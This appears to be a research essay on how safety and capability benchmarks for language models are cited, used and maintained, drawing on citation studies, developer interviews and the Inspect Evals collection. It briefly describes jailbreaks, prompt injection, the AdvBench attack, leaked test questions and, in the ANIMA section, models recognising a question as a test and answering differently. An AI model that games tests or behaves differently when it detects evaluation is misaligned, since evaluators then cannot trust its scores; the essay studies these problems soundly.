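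Averaging citations over each paper's whole life would still favor the correction. MMLU's first two years came before ChatGPT, when the field was much smaller, while the correction has been public only during the boom. It would be fairer to count the citations each paper has received since June 2024.

Some developers and researchers have adopted the corrected version, though often alongside the original. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, lists both MMLU and MMLU-Redux among its tests. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), a study of how to compare models in finer detail, uses MMLU-Redux and two other datasets, but not the original MMLU. It still cites the MMLU paper as the source of the questions.

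So the original authors gain a citation even from a researcher who has stopped using their version. Because Gema and colleagues gave their correction its own name and paper, they gain a citation too, unlike the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified. But publishing separately left MMLU itself unchanged. At the time of the paper, the team had not added its suggested answers to MMLU's key, and anyone who downloaded MMLU still got the faulty questions.

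The better-known successor is MMLU-Pro, a harder test that another group built partly from MMLU's questions. Gema and colleagues found that some of the original errors remained in it. Companies have a reason to prefer a harder test, because it separates strong models again, whereas removing errors from MMLU pushes most scores closer to the maximum. Two examples of adoption aren't enough to tell how many users chose each version, but the errors evidently didn't deter the developers of recent models who reported MMLU or MMLU-Pro.

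Gema and colleagues left 8,342 questions unchecked and invited others to continue. At 407 questions per expert, checking the rest would take about 20 more people. They would be adding labels to a dataset that already has a name, a paper and 16 authors, so they would have trouble presenting the result as new.

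## Citations to safety benchmarks for language models

The comparison of MMLU with ETHICS involved only two papers. Chu and colleagues compared 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks for language models with 382 other papers on the same safety topics, and also tried to run the benchmarks' code. Their results can help a safety researcher decide whether to build a benchmark or do other safety work, but are much less useful for choosing between a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark.

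### Finding the papers

The study covers jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards; prompt injections, which insert misleading instructions into the text a model reads; and hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. Chu and colleagues looked for papers released between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 1 November 2024.

The researchers looked for benchmarks by searching two indexes of academic papers, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar, for each topic together with "benchmark", "evaluation" or "assessment". They found 39 candidates. After they dropped surveys, papers on unrelated subjects (such as jailbreaking iPhones) and papers that only used someone else's benchmark, 31 remained.

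A search for hallucination returned about 37,100 papers, most of which mentioned the problem only as background, so the team instead took the 382 papers in its comparison group from four reading lists of safety research on GitHub. Those lists also included all 31 benchmark papers.

A paper gets onto a reading list because somebody noticed it, so the comparison group probably leaves out most uncited papers. Chu and colleagues argue that this makes their comparison cautious, since benchmarks would look better next to average papers. This is right if they found every benchmark, as they believe they did. But all 31 were on the lists, which is a little suspicious because a search that reached obscure benchmarks should have found at least one that the lists had missed.

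### Comparing citations pair by pair

The benchmark papers averaged 30.6 citations, against 47.8 for the others. Their citation density was also lower, at 0.095 citations a day against 0.114, or about 35 a year against 42. But a few highly cited papers can dominate an average, so Chu and colleagues based their conclusions on a method that compares papers in pairs.

Take every possible pair of one benchmark paper and one other paper. Let *W* be the share of pairs in which the benchmark paper has the higher citation density, and *L* the share in which it has the lower one. Cliff's delta is *W* − *L*. It is 1 if the benchmark paper always wins, −1 if it always loses, and 0 if wins and losses balance. (Chu and colleagues subtract the other way round, so a lead for benchmarks appears in their results as a negative number.)

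Suppose that three benchmark papers have densities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and four other papers have densities of 0.02, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.60. The first two benchmark papers each have a higher density than two of the four, and the third has a higher density than three. The benchmark paper is therefore higher in seven of the 12 pairs and lower in five, so delta is (7 − 5)/12, or about 0.17. The other papers still have the higher average, 0.20 against 0.12, because of the one with a density of 0.60.

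The real data show the same combination. Pairing each of the 31 benchmark papers with each of the 382 others gives 11,842 pairs, and delta for citation density is 0.112 in the benchmarks' favour. If there are no ties, *W* and *L* add up to 1, so *W* is (1 + 0.112)/2, or about 56%. A benchmark paper therefore has a higher citation density than another safety paper slightly more often than not, even though benchmark papers have a lower average. Three of the 42 safety researchers surveyed for the study had a similar impression, describing other work as having a "higher upper bound but also a very low lower bound".

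The lead is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.309). If benchmark papers and other papers were cited alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 31% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for delta runs from −0.090 to 0.310, so a benchmark paper might win between 45.5% and 65.5% of pairs.

This doesn't prove that the two kinds of paper are cited equally. Chu and colleagues calculate that they had an 88% chance of detecting a delta of 0.33, which corresponds to winning 66.5% of pairs, and conclude that any real difference is small. But if benchmark papers won 60% of pairs, that would matter to a student choosing a project, and judging by the width of the interval, a study of this size would miss it about half the time.

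Even at the lower end of the interval, benchmark papers win 45.5% of pairs, so a safety researcher who builds a benchmark probably gives up few citations in a typical case. The researcher may give up some chance of writing a very highly cited paper.

The result is harder to interpret because the two groups cover different mixes of topics. Jailbreak papers make up 64% of the comparison group but only 39% of the benchmarks, while hallucination papers make up 27% of the comparison group and 42% of the benchmarks. Benchmark papers had the higher average citation density on jailbreaks and prompt injection, but on hallucination their averages were below 60% of the other papers' on most measures. The 56% figure combines these three comparisons and might change if each topic had the same weight in both groups. Testing each topic separately would do little to clarify the result, because there were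 only six prompt injection benchmarks.

### GitHub stars

When one benchmark was paired with one other paper, the benchmark's code had more GitHub stars in about 67% of pairs and more stars per day in about 65%. Both differences were significant, and they stayed significant when the team left out any one benchmark. The comparison covers only papers with public code, which were 27 benchmarks and 168 other papers. Benchmarks were much more likely than other papers to have public code (87% against 44%).

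The explanation is fairly obvious. People need a benchmark's questions and usually its code to use it, so they bookmark the page, but they can cite a paper about a new safeguard without running the safeguard.

Stars per day and citations per day were only moderately correlated among the benchmarks (0.47). A benchmark can therefore be popular with programmers but add little to its authors' h-indexes.

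### Well-known authors

A benchmark's citation count correlated most strongly with the h-index of its most prominent author (rank correlation 0.73). The h-index's correlation with citation density, which adjusts for a paper's age, was 0.71.

Chu and colleagues don't claim that fame causes citations. Researchers may notice work by people they have heard of, or prominent researchers may build better benchmarks, and the study had no measure of scientific quality that could separate these explanations. A benchmark's success is unlikely to explain its author's high h-index, because a single paper can raise an h-index by at most one.

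The most prominent author is often the head of the group rather than the student who did most of the work. If reputation attracts users, a student who joins a well-known group has an advantage before starting work on a benchmark. This fits Ott and colleagues' finding that, among datasets in general, the popular ones came disproportionately from leading institutions.

Citation density had no significant relationship with having an author from industry (*p* = 0.834), the authors' region (*p* = 0.152), or publication at a leading conference (*p* = 0.072). Conference publication came closest to significance. With only 31 papers split into three groups by venue, the study could easily have missed a real effect, so it is poor evidence that peer review doesn't matter. Of the 42 researchers surveyed, 17 thought that venue affects a paper's influence and 21 thought it doesn't.

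### Running the code

Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately tried to run every benchmark's example scripts on a powerful server. They followed its instructions, fixed whatever broke, and gave up after four hours. When their results differed, the team recorded the better one. This took more than 220 hours of work. The study's percentages correspond to the following counts.

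| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 |
| Ran after changes | 9 |
| Did not run | 3 |
| No public code to run | 7 |

Twelve of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran as published. Chu and colleagues write at one point that the other 61% of repositories needed changes, but that figure includes seven papers with no code. Of the 24 benchmarks with code, half ran without changes.

Typical problems included file paths that existed only on the author's computer and missing software version numbers. Even the benchmarks that worked took about two hours on average from the start of setup to the first successful run. In the survey, 32 of the 42 researchers said they typically spend less than two hours deciding whether a repository is usable.

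Benchmark code can also stop working when nobody has edited it. Many benchmarks send their questions to a model through OpenAI's software library, and version 1.0 changed the commands that the library accepts. Of the 27 benchmark repositories, 21 used the library and six had problems connected with the change. One tester rewrote the commands by following OpenAI's guide, while the other wrote extra code to make the old commands work. If two research groups repair a benchmark in different ways like this and publish their scores, readers will assume that they ran an identical test.

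Benchmarks with runnable code had significantly higher citation density than benchmarks with no accessible code (*p* = 0.004). So did those that ran without changes (*p* = 0.005), while those that needed changes did not differ significantly from those with no code. The comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to repair a benchmark is between those that ran as published and those that needed repairs. The study found no significant difference between these two groups, so it doesn't show that repairs bring citations. Popularity could also lead to working code, because a benchmark with many users gets more bug reports and its developers have more reason to fix the bugs.

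To measure coding standards, the team used Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and untidy style and scores it out of 10. Neither this score nor any other measure of code quality correlated significantly with citations or stars. Nor did measures of upkeep, including how often authors changed the code and how quickly they answered questions. This is the most direct evidence here that maintenance brings no extra citations, but it isn't strong, because the team could have missed a modest reward. With 27 repositories, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant in a single test, and the team applied a stricter threshold because it ran many tests.

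### Who keeps working on their code

Benchmark authors were more active on GitHub than those who wrote other safety papers. They had recorded more changes to their code in about 69% of pairs, and on average they made a change roughly every three days, compared with every six days for the others. They also seemed to answer questions faster, but when the team repeated the test 31 times, leaving out a different benchmark each time, the difference remained significant in only 16 cases.

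A count of code changes doesn't distinguish building a benchmark from maintaining it. An author who makes 200 changes in the month before release and none afterwards looks very active by this count. The time since the last change is a better measure of continued work, and the two groups did not differ significantly on it. So benchmark authors do more work on their code, but it isn't clear that they maintain it for longer.

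The code did not noticeably improve over the two years either. Later benchmarks were no more likely to run, and only the share with installation instructions rose significantly. Just two of the 31 came with guidance on responsible use, although many contain harmful requests or harmful answers from models.

Chu and colleagues blame academic incentives. Reviewers and citation counts reward a benchmark's novelty and influence, regardless of the state of its code. The burden often falls on junior researchers, who spend their days getting the code to run and have little say over how the field assigns credit. Chu and colleagues also point to constantly changing libraries and short academic grants as practical obstacles.

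This reading of their results is plausible, but they did not test it by asking benchmark authors why they stopped fixing things. Some of their survey responses count against it. Twenty of the 42 researchers said better code makes them more willing to cite a paper, while 14 said it makes no difference. However, people may overstate how much they care about quality, and 36 of the 42 would accept code that runs after some debugging.

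### The missing capability benchmarks

The study's main limitation is that all 382 papers are about safety. It compares safety benchmarks with other kinds of safety research, but compares neither with capability benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for a large, matched set of papers.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, estimated in *Still a drop in the bucket* that articles in AI safety research as a whole averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles. The estimate covers about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. A year earlier, ETO had put the safety average at 33 in *The state of global AI safety research*. These numbers are rough because ETO defines safety very broadly and uses a machine learning model to identify the articles.

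ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced newer data for 2019 to 2024, which ETO breaks down by the country where authors work. The table compares citations per safety article with ETO's figures for all AI articles.

| Country | Safety articles | All AI articles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 26.9 | 13.9 | 1.94 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 1.59 |
| France | 32.0 | 22.0 | 1.45 |
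| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 1.42 |
| Canada | 39.8 | 30.0 | 1.33 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 | 1.19 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 | 1.14 |
| Italy | 25.5 | 22.5 | 1.13 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 1.11 |

Safety articles are cited more than AI articles in all nine countries, but in eight of them the ratio is below the 1.75 in the older worldwide figures. Part of the worldwide lead probably comes from American authors, whose articles are highly cited on any AI topic and who appear on 21% of safety articles but only 14% of AI articles. However, safety research grew faster than AI research in all nine countries, so the average safety article has had less time to collect citations, and adjusting for age would increase the lead.

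The pattern is less consistent among companies. At Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba, the average safety article had more citations than the average AI article, but at Microsoft, IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Baidu it had fewer. Meta's safety articles averaged 70.5 citations, compared with 112.2 for its AI articles.

If safety papers are cited more than AI papers in general, and safety benchmarks are cited about as much as other safety papers, then safety benchmarks may well be cited more than the average AI paper. But that average is a low standard, because it includes many applied papers that few people outside one speciality would cite (about 10% of AI research in English concerns medicine, according to ETO). Capability benchmarks may exceed it by much more. ETO's figures are compatible with capability benchmarks averaging 80 citations, in which case safety benchmarks are poorly rewarded by comparison,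 or 20, in which case they do well.

Capability benchmarks probably have more potential users than safety benchmarks. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. Safety's share rose from 0.3% to 8.3%, so safety benchmarks have far more potential users than they did in 2019. But a safety paper may also run capability tests, to check that a safeguard hasn't made the model less capable, while a paper on coding has little reason to run a jailbreak test.

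### What developers choose to report

The closest thing to a direct comparison of safety and capability benchmarks covers their use by companies, not citations. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, looked at whether the developers of seven well-known models had reported results on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. They had reported 36 of 63 possible results for capability and five of 63 for safety and responsible AI.

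The size of the gap depends partly on which nine tests Stanford HAI chose for each group, but the gap is too large for that choice to explain all of it. It is also consistent with Baack and colleagues' finding that model announcements didn't include any safety benchmarks. Stanford HAI cautions that companies do test for safety internally. But companies rarely use a shared set of public tests when they report the results, so the outside researchers who build public tests get little of the attention.

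*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) catalogued 144 public safety datasets and looked for them in the documents that accompanied 29 leading models, as of July 2024. Developers had used only 14 of the datasets, six of them just once. Of the 16 releases that reported any safety results, 11 relied at least partly on private data.

The most popular dataset was TruthfulQA, used in eight releases, which tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. Röttger and colleagues note that developers often presented it as a test of capability. Like GPQA, it may have gained users because it also tests knowledge. Hallucination benchmarks can also be used to test both safety and knowledge. They make up 13 of the 31 benchmarks in Chu and colleagues' study, but were not the most cited.

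New safety datasets also had to compete with older ones. More than two-thirds of the 144 came out in 2023 or 2024, but the five that developers used most were all from 2020 to 2022. Getting a dataset published was easier than getting developers to use it. Conferences on language processing had accepted 68 of the datasets, and NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML had accepted another 33.

### AdvBench and its 2,600 citations

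A safety test set can nevertheless become highly cited without being published at a conference. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing whether a model refuses, had more than 2,600 citations while its paper was still a preprint, according to *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Solanke's (2026) catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks. For comparison, the 31 benchmark papers in Chu and colleagues' study averaged 30.6 citations by late 2024. Solanke uses the case to warn that a field can build on work that nobody has formally reviewed.

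However, the AdvBench paper also introduced a method of attacking chatbots, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* announced the paper as the discovery of a weakness in them. The 2,600 citations therefore include papers that used the test set, compared their own attack with this one, proposed a defence against this attack, or mentioned it as an example of the danger. No published breakdown separates these groups. The total shows that the paper was influential, but it could greatly overstate how many citations the test set would have earned alone.

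Including or leaving out a single paper like this can determine the result of a comparison that uses averages. Adding one paper with 2,600 citations to the 31 benchmark papers would raise their average from 30.6 to about 111, more than twice the other papers' 47.8. This is only an illustration, because the counts come from different years. In the pairwise comparison, the benchmarks' share of wins would rise only from about 56% to 57%, even if the new paper had a higher citation density than all 382 other papers.

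## Why developers of safety benchmarks stop updating them

Chu and colleagues blamed academic incentives for the poor state of benchmark code, but they hadn't asked benchmark developers why they stopped working on it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked this in *Between Rigor and Reality*, for which they interviewed five people who had developed or maintained safety benchmarks for generative AI. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each. Four of the interviewees worked in companies at the time and one in a university, and at least two of the four also had significant experience in universities. Their work covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

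Only one of the five had regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

### The developers' reasons

The developers generally thought that updates would take too much time and money and bring them too little benefit. One, who worked on bias and toxicity, had meant to keep improving his benchmark. His team put it on Hugging Face, presented it at a conference and talked to people there, but never found out whether any company or research group had adopted it. With no sign of any users, he saw little reason to continue.

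The university researcher, who worked on mental health, had trouble getting the new data he needed to update his benchmark. Such data is hard to obtain in his field, presumably because people's conversations about their mental health are private.

Li and colleagues emphasize the lack of feedback, which they argue takes away both a developer's motive for updating a benchmark and the information needed to do it well. This is plausible, but only the bias and toxicity developer clearly gave a lack of feedback as his reason for stopping. The evidence that feedback is scarce is stronger. Two of the five developers had tried out or adapted their benchmarks with real clients and still didn't know how widely anyone else used them, and the 30 dataset curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed had the same difficulty.

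Hearing nothing from users may also be an accurate sign that a benchmark has few of them, since developers of leading models had used only a small fraction of the safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues catalogued. In that case, moving on to another project may be sensible. However, an author may also hear nothing about a popular dataset, because people can download it without asking and companies often keep their safety tests private. Authors therefore can't easily tell whether their datasets are being used.

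The participants who worked at companies did keep other safety tests up to date. They evaluated their employers' products with internal tests rather than published benchmarks. These tests drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One participant said that this internal system "constantly adapts". An internal test informs decisions about a product, so somebody notices when it stops being useful and the company pays to fix it. Often nobody does either for a public benchmark. People in the same jobs maintained internal tests but neglected public ones, which supports the explanation based on incentives.

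### How safety tests go out of date

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) distinguishes corrective maintenance, which fixes errors, from adaptive maintenance, which keeps a dataset useful as the world changes. Replacing a wrong answer in MMLU's key would be corrective. Safety tests also need a lot of adaptive maintenance, because new ways to cause harm and new subjects for bad advice emerge.

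One of the five developers said, as an example, that bad advice about the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy had recently become common online. A test of medical misinformation written before these drugs became popular would probably have no questions about them. A model could get full marks and still recommend a dangerous dose. Checking the old test's answer key would not reveal the problem, because the answers would all still be correct.

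The definition of harm can change too. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting human-labelled datasets, warns that labels may depend on legal definitions or medical standards that institutions later revise. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar problem with fairness. As ideas about it change, a curator can update or withdraw a dataset, but other people may go on using the old copies.

Li and colleagues designed their questions around this kind of change and explicitly excluded the leaking of test questions into training data. The participants brought up leaks anyway, and treated them as a more immediate concern. Companies train models on text from the web, which can include published benchmarks. Suppose a safety test asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's front door, and that question ends up in a model's training data along with examples of refusals. The model may learn to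 refuse that question but still explain how to pick the lock on a neighbour's shed. Its score would go up although it had become hardly any safer.

A published question becomes less trustworthy over time. The one developer who regularly updated his benchmark went further, believing that a question is valid only until he shares it with somebody. This is a bit too strong, because a model that finished training before a question was published can't have learned from it, unless it can search the web during the test. The leaks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified were also only partial.

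He therefore estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes, and keeping a benchmark in use means building a new dataset each time one expires. If a dataset takes six months to build and is useful for 18 months, keeping the test going for six years would require four datasets and two years of work. A developer who publishes one dataset and never updates it spends six months and can get a paper out of it. The other 18 months of work bring no further paper unless the developer can present the new versions as separate contributions.

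### Keeping the questions secret

A developer can make a benchmark last longer by not publishing its questions. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score such precautions. It lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and gives each a severity between 0 and 1. Each also starts with a likelihood of 1, on the assumption that the problem is certain to occur. A precaution reduces the severity, the likelihood or both, and the benchmark earns points equal to the reduction in the product of the two.

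A company that can run a test as often as it likes can keep adjusting its model until the score improves. McGregor and colleagues give this problem a severity of 0.8. Restricting access to the test cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, earns these points, while WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, earns none. The numbers are expert estimates, not measurements of how often companies do this.

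McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a benchmark secret has drawbacks. Researchers can learn more from a benchmark they can download, and a public benchmark may advance their work faster. It is also easier to use and therefore probably easier to cite. An author who wants citations has a reason to publish everything, even though this shortens the benchmark's useful life.

A restricted benchmark also needs someone to run it for other people and enforce the rules. *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons's account of its benchmark, includes a risk register with a category for upkeep. One risk is that developers will tune their models to the sample questions, and one listed countermeasure is a signed agreement not to. A consortium can negotiate such agreements with large companies, but a doctoral student who has just finished a benchmark would find that very difficult.

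### Getting experts to agree on what is harmful

Many safety benchmarks also need people to decide which answers are harmful. The mental health researcher in Li and colleagues' study recruited clinical experts for this, but even psychiatrists struggled to agree. His team held training sessions and large group discussions, and then had the experts label the data in several rounds. He said this was extremely hard to organise because of everyone's schedules.

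The usual measures of agreement allow for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two psychiatrists read the same 100 answers from a chatbot, and each marks 20 as harmful. If they both mark the same ten and both accept 70 others, they agree on 80 of the 100 answers, but on only ten of the 30 that at least one of them found harmful. If each had picked 20 answers at random, they would have agreed on about 68, because each accepts most answers (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

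More training might raise that number, but it is not obvious that a higher number would be better. One of the five developers, who worked on including different points of view, saw disagreement as a real feature of safety. The stereotypes people recognise in Western countries, for instance, may differ from those elsewhere. She wanted benchmarks to represent the range of opinion instead of forcing raters to agree. Such a benchmark may be harder to publish, because some curators in Zhao and colleagues' study expected reviewers to ask for agreement scores and treat a low score as a sign of bad data.

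Disagreement about labels is very common in safety work. Li and colleagues report that 94% of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed disclosed some uncertainty about their labels. Many authors set a minimum level of agreement and drop borderline items. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes the cases on which a model's judgement would be most interesting to test.

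All this makes updates expensive. A developer who adds 200 questions about weight-loss drugs has to bring the experts back or find new ones. New experts may be stricter, so a model's score could fall even though the model hasn't changed. By contrast, one competent person can usually check the answer to a new arithmetic problem. But people can disagree about capability questions too. The experts who checked MMLU's virology questions disagreed about which were faulty, and one of Li and colleagues' participants had found serious disagreement between raters in highly cited image recognition tests.

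### Stale repositories

Five interviews are too few to show how common neglect is, but Solanke catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. He classed 137 of their GitHub repositories (70%) and 96 of their Hugging Face datasets as stale. The share of stale repositories may be higher than 70%, since some of the 195 benchmarks may have no GitHub repository.

However, Solanke doesn't define "stale", so the 70% could include benchmarks whose code hadn't changed for three months, or only those unchanged for two years. Many of the benchmarks were also fairly old by the time he counted. The largest number, 57, came out in 2023.

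Only seven of the 195 benchmarks are in the catalogue's "Popular" tier, the top of a scale whose other levels are high, medium and low complexity. Solanke counts a benchmark as popular if it has become a clear standard in its community or has strong, verified citations, but doesn't say how many citations it needs. The small number in this tier fits the earlier evidence that a few benchmarks get most of the attention, but it doesn't show how little the other 188 are used.

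Solanke also writes that 36% of the benchmarks circulate only as preprints, but he counts 46 of these, which is 24% of 195. The 36% makes sense if it refers only to benchmarks whose place of publication he knew, which would be about 128. Preprint status can only show whether reviewers have accepted a paper, so it can't be used to judge whether its authors still maintain the benchmark.

In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 related software tools, which test how well AI systems cope with attacks and unexpected inputs. They called a project inactive if nobody had changed its main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Twenty-two were inactive, five were active, and the owners of the last one had made it read-only. The typical project lasted about 3.4 years before going 180 days without a change.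 An estimated 92% were still active after one year, but only 30% after five.

Owotogbe and colleagues point out that an inactive tool may still work well. The same is true of benchmarks, and some developers leave them unchanged on purpose. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test of whether software can spot malicious add-ons for AI agents, permanently freezes the version used in the paper. If its developers find a wrong label, they will publish a new release and leave the old one as it was, so that earlier scores still refer to the same questions. Any rule based on recent changes would class a repository containing only the frozen version as stale, even though its developers had done what they promised.

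People may also use a benchmark through a copy of it. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) combines five existing safety tests, including BBQ and XSTest. Researchers who run *HELM Safety* use BBQ's questions even if BBQ's authors haven't updated their repository for years.

So a stale benchmark isn't necessarily abandoned, but it often isn't finished either. Frozen questions can still leak or miss new kinds of harm, and the code around them can break when other software changes, as Chu and colleagues found. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers clearly mark a benchmark as retired when they stop maintaining it. Solanke doesn't report how many of the 137 stale repositories carry such a notice, so we can't tell which are finished and which are abandoned. The benchmark whose developer had planned to improve it and then gave up is better described as abandoned.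 Chu and colleagues found more activity in safety benchmark repositories than in those of other safety papers, but no clear sign that it lasted longer.

### Are capability benchmarks any better maintained?

Li and colleagues found their participants through professional contacts and social media, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the sample. Even in a random sample, four out of five developers doing no maintenance would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 99%. They also warn that interviewees like to appear competent. That should have led participants to exaggerate their maintenance work, so it is unlikely to explain why four of them admitted to doing none. The study is useful for the reasons developers gave, but it provides almost no basis for estimating how many stop.

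It also has no comparison group. Nobody seems to have published similar interviews with developers of capability benchmarks about why they do or don't update them, and other evidence on whether the two groups differ is mixed.

One case does suggest that safety gets less attention. In mid-2025, the political scientist Jeff Ding checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks for *Abandoned?*, published in ChinAI, his newsletter on Chinese AI. The SuperCLUE group had posted updates to its other benchmarks about once a week since September 2023, but none about the safety benchmark it launched that month. That benchmark's GitHub page had last changed in January 2024. The group clearly had the staff to update benchmarks, so a general lack of resources can't explain the difference.

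Of the other two, Flames had last changed in December 2023, a month after its release. The third came from a government-linked think tank, which published new results every quarter, though its early 2025 results covered only hallucination. Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh for the benchmarks without updates, because he might have missed something and companies can run some of these tests themselves. SuperCLUE had also helped release a separate AI security benchmark in December 2024.

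*BetterBench*, however, gives slight evidence that developers maintain safety benchmarks better than capability benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on three aspects of maintenance: whether the developers had checked in the past year that the code was usable, whether they maintained a way for users to send feedback, and whether they named a contact person. Sixteen of the 24 were for large general-purpose models. By the definitions used here, six of those are safety benchmarks and ten are capability benchmarks. Comparing each safety benchmark with each capability benchmark gives 60 pairs, and the safety benchmark ranks higher in 38 of them (63%).

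That lead is too small, and comes from too few benchmarks, to show that safety benchmarks are better maintained. With only three criteria, some of the 16 benchmarks are almost certainly tied, so part of the order is arbitrary. Age also affects the ranking, because recent code is more likely to have been checked recently, and the two highest-ranked safety benchmarks, MACHIAVELLI and DecodingTrust, came out in 2023. The criteria also don't cover whether anyone had updated the questions, which is what Li and colleagues asked about.

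Developers also neglect datasets and benchmarks outside safety. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) describes driving datasets that become unusable after students graduate and grants end, as links break and nobody updates the code. NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track asked for maintenance plans, but *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) found information about maintenance in only about 54% of the papers it examined from that track.

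MMLU had the lowest maintenance score in *BetterBench*, followed by the maths benchmark GSM8K. Both are capability benchmarks, and their developers almost certainly knew that people were using them. Lack of feedback may well have discouraged the developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed, but knowing that a benchmark has thousands of users is evidently not enough to make its developers maintain it.

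## Inspect Evals and paid jobs in maintaining evaluations

Inspect Evals, a free public collection of evaluations for language models, includes versions of MMLU and GSM8K. Its maintainers, who did not create either benchmark, keep these versions working. They work under a contract with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, so they have a reason to fix other people's benchmarks even if nobody cites them for it.

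Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a few examples for Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire, a member of AISI's technical staff, named Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, as partners. By May 2026 the collection held more than 120 evaluations, made up of over 200 tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*.

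Inspect Evals includes capability benchmarks such as SWE-bench and GPQA, and safety benchmarks such as BBQ and AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful requests. The same team maintains both kinds. Once a safety benchmark is in the collection, its upkeep doesn't depend on whether companies want to advertise their scores on it.

Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* favors benchmarks that other researchers already use or cite, that come from well-known institutions, and that are still difficult for leading models. The maintainers generally turn down an individual's benchmark if nobody else has published or adopted it. This is sensible for a small team, but it means that paid upkeep goes mostly to benchmarks whose authors already have citations.

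### Adding a benchmark

Adding a benchmark meant rewriting its code to run in Inspect. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers did much of this work. Groups of five to ten engineers worked for five weeks under one project manager. They first wrote a plan of what the benchmark covered and how to score it, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. They then wrote the code, checked a partner's work on part of the data, and submitted the result for a final review.

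Volunteers mainly checked whether a leading model scored within 5% of the published result. A full run can be expensive, so they often used a random sample that cost no more than $100 or covered 10% to 20% of the questions. Suppose a model scores 70% on all 500 questions of a benchmark, and a volunteer tests it on 100 of them. Even with perfect code, the score will be off by more than five points roughly one time in five. Abbas and colleagues accept that small samples add noise. They also found that mismatches were fairly common because benchmark authors often don't publish the exact settings they used, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

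Rewriting a benchmark can also change what it measures. Inspect Evals has a version of *scBench*, a test in which AI agents analyse data on gene activity in single cells. Each task has a ten-minute limit, including the time to download the data. The first download takes about four minutes on average and up to ten for larger files, so an agent can run out of time before it starts the analysis. The maintainers warn users about this and suggest a 20-minute limit. They also note that Inspect cuts off outputs at 16 kilobytes, whereas the original test allowed about a megabyte. Users need to know about these differences, but a list of them is unlikely to be enough for a research paper.

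### Five months of changes to one evaluation

Inspect Evals' *ANIMA* includes a dated record of changes to a test of how well models reason about animal welfare. Two groups, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures, created the test.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The code waits and tries again if Hugging Face's servers don't respond |
| January 2026 | The code uses a fixed version of the questions |
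| February 2026 | The model that grades the answers gets new instructions, and the default number of repetitions falls from ten to five |
| March 2026 | Five new questions replace five that models might recognise as a test |
| May 2026 | The evaluation, previously called the Animal Harm Benchmark, becomes ANIMA |

Before January, the code always downloaded the latest questions. When the creators moved from version 2.0 to 2.1, anyone who reran the evaluation automatically got the new version, and a model's score could change for no apparent reason. The fix was easy to write once someone had noticed the problem.

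The March change is adaptive maintenance, which most of the developers Li and colleagues interviewed had not done. If a model detects that a question is a test, a good answer may not show how it would respond to a real user. The new questions cover the same aspects of moral reasoning in more realistic situations. They are stored in Sentient Futures's account on Hugging Face, so the creators probably wrote them and the maintainers reviewed the change. If so, the paid maintainers gave the creators an organised way to publish corrections rather than taking their place.

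Maintenance has missed at least one error. According to ANIMA's page, a grader gives 0 when an answer meets a criterion and 1 when it doesn't, but higher scores are also supposed to be better, so one of these descriptions must be wrong.

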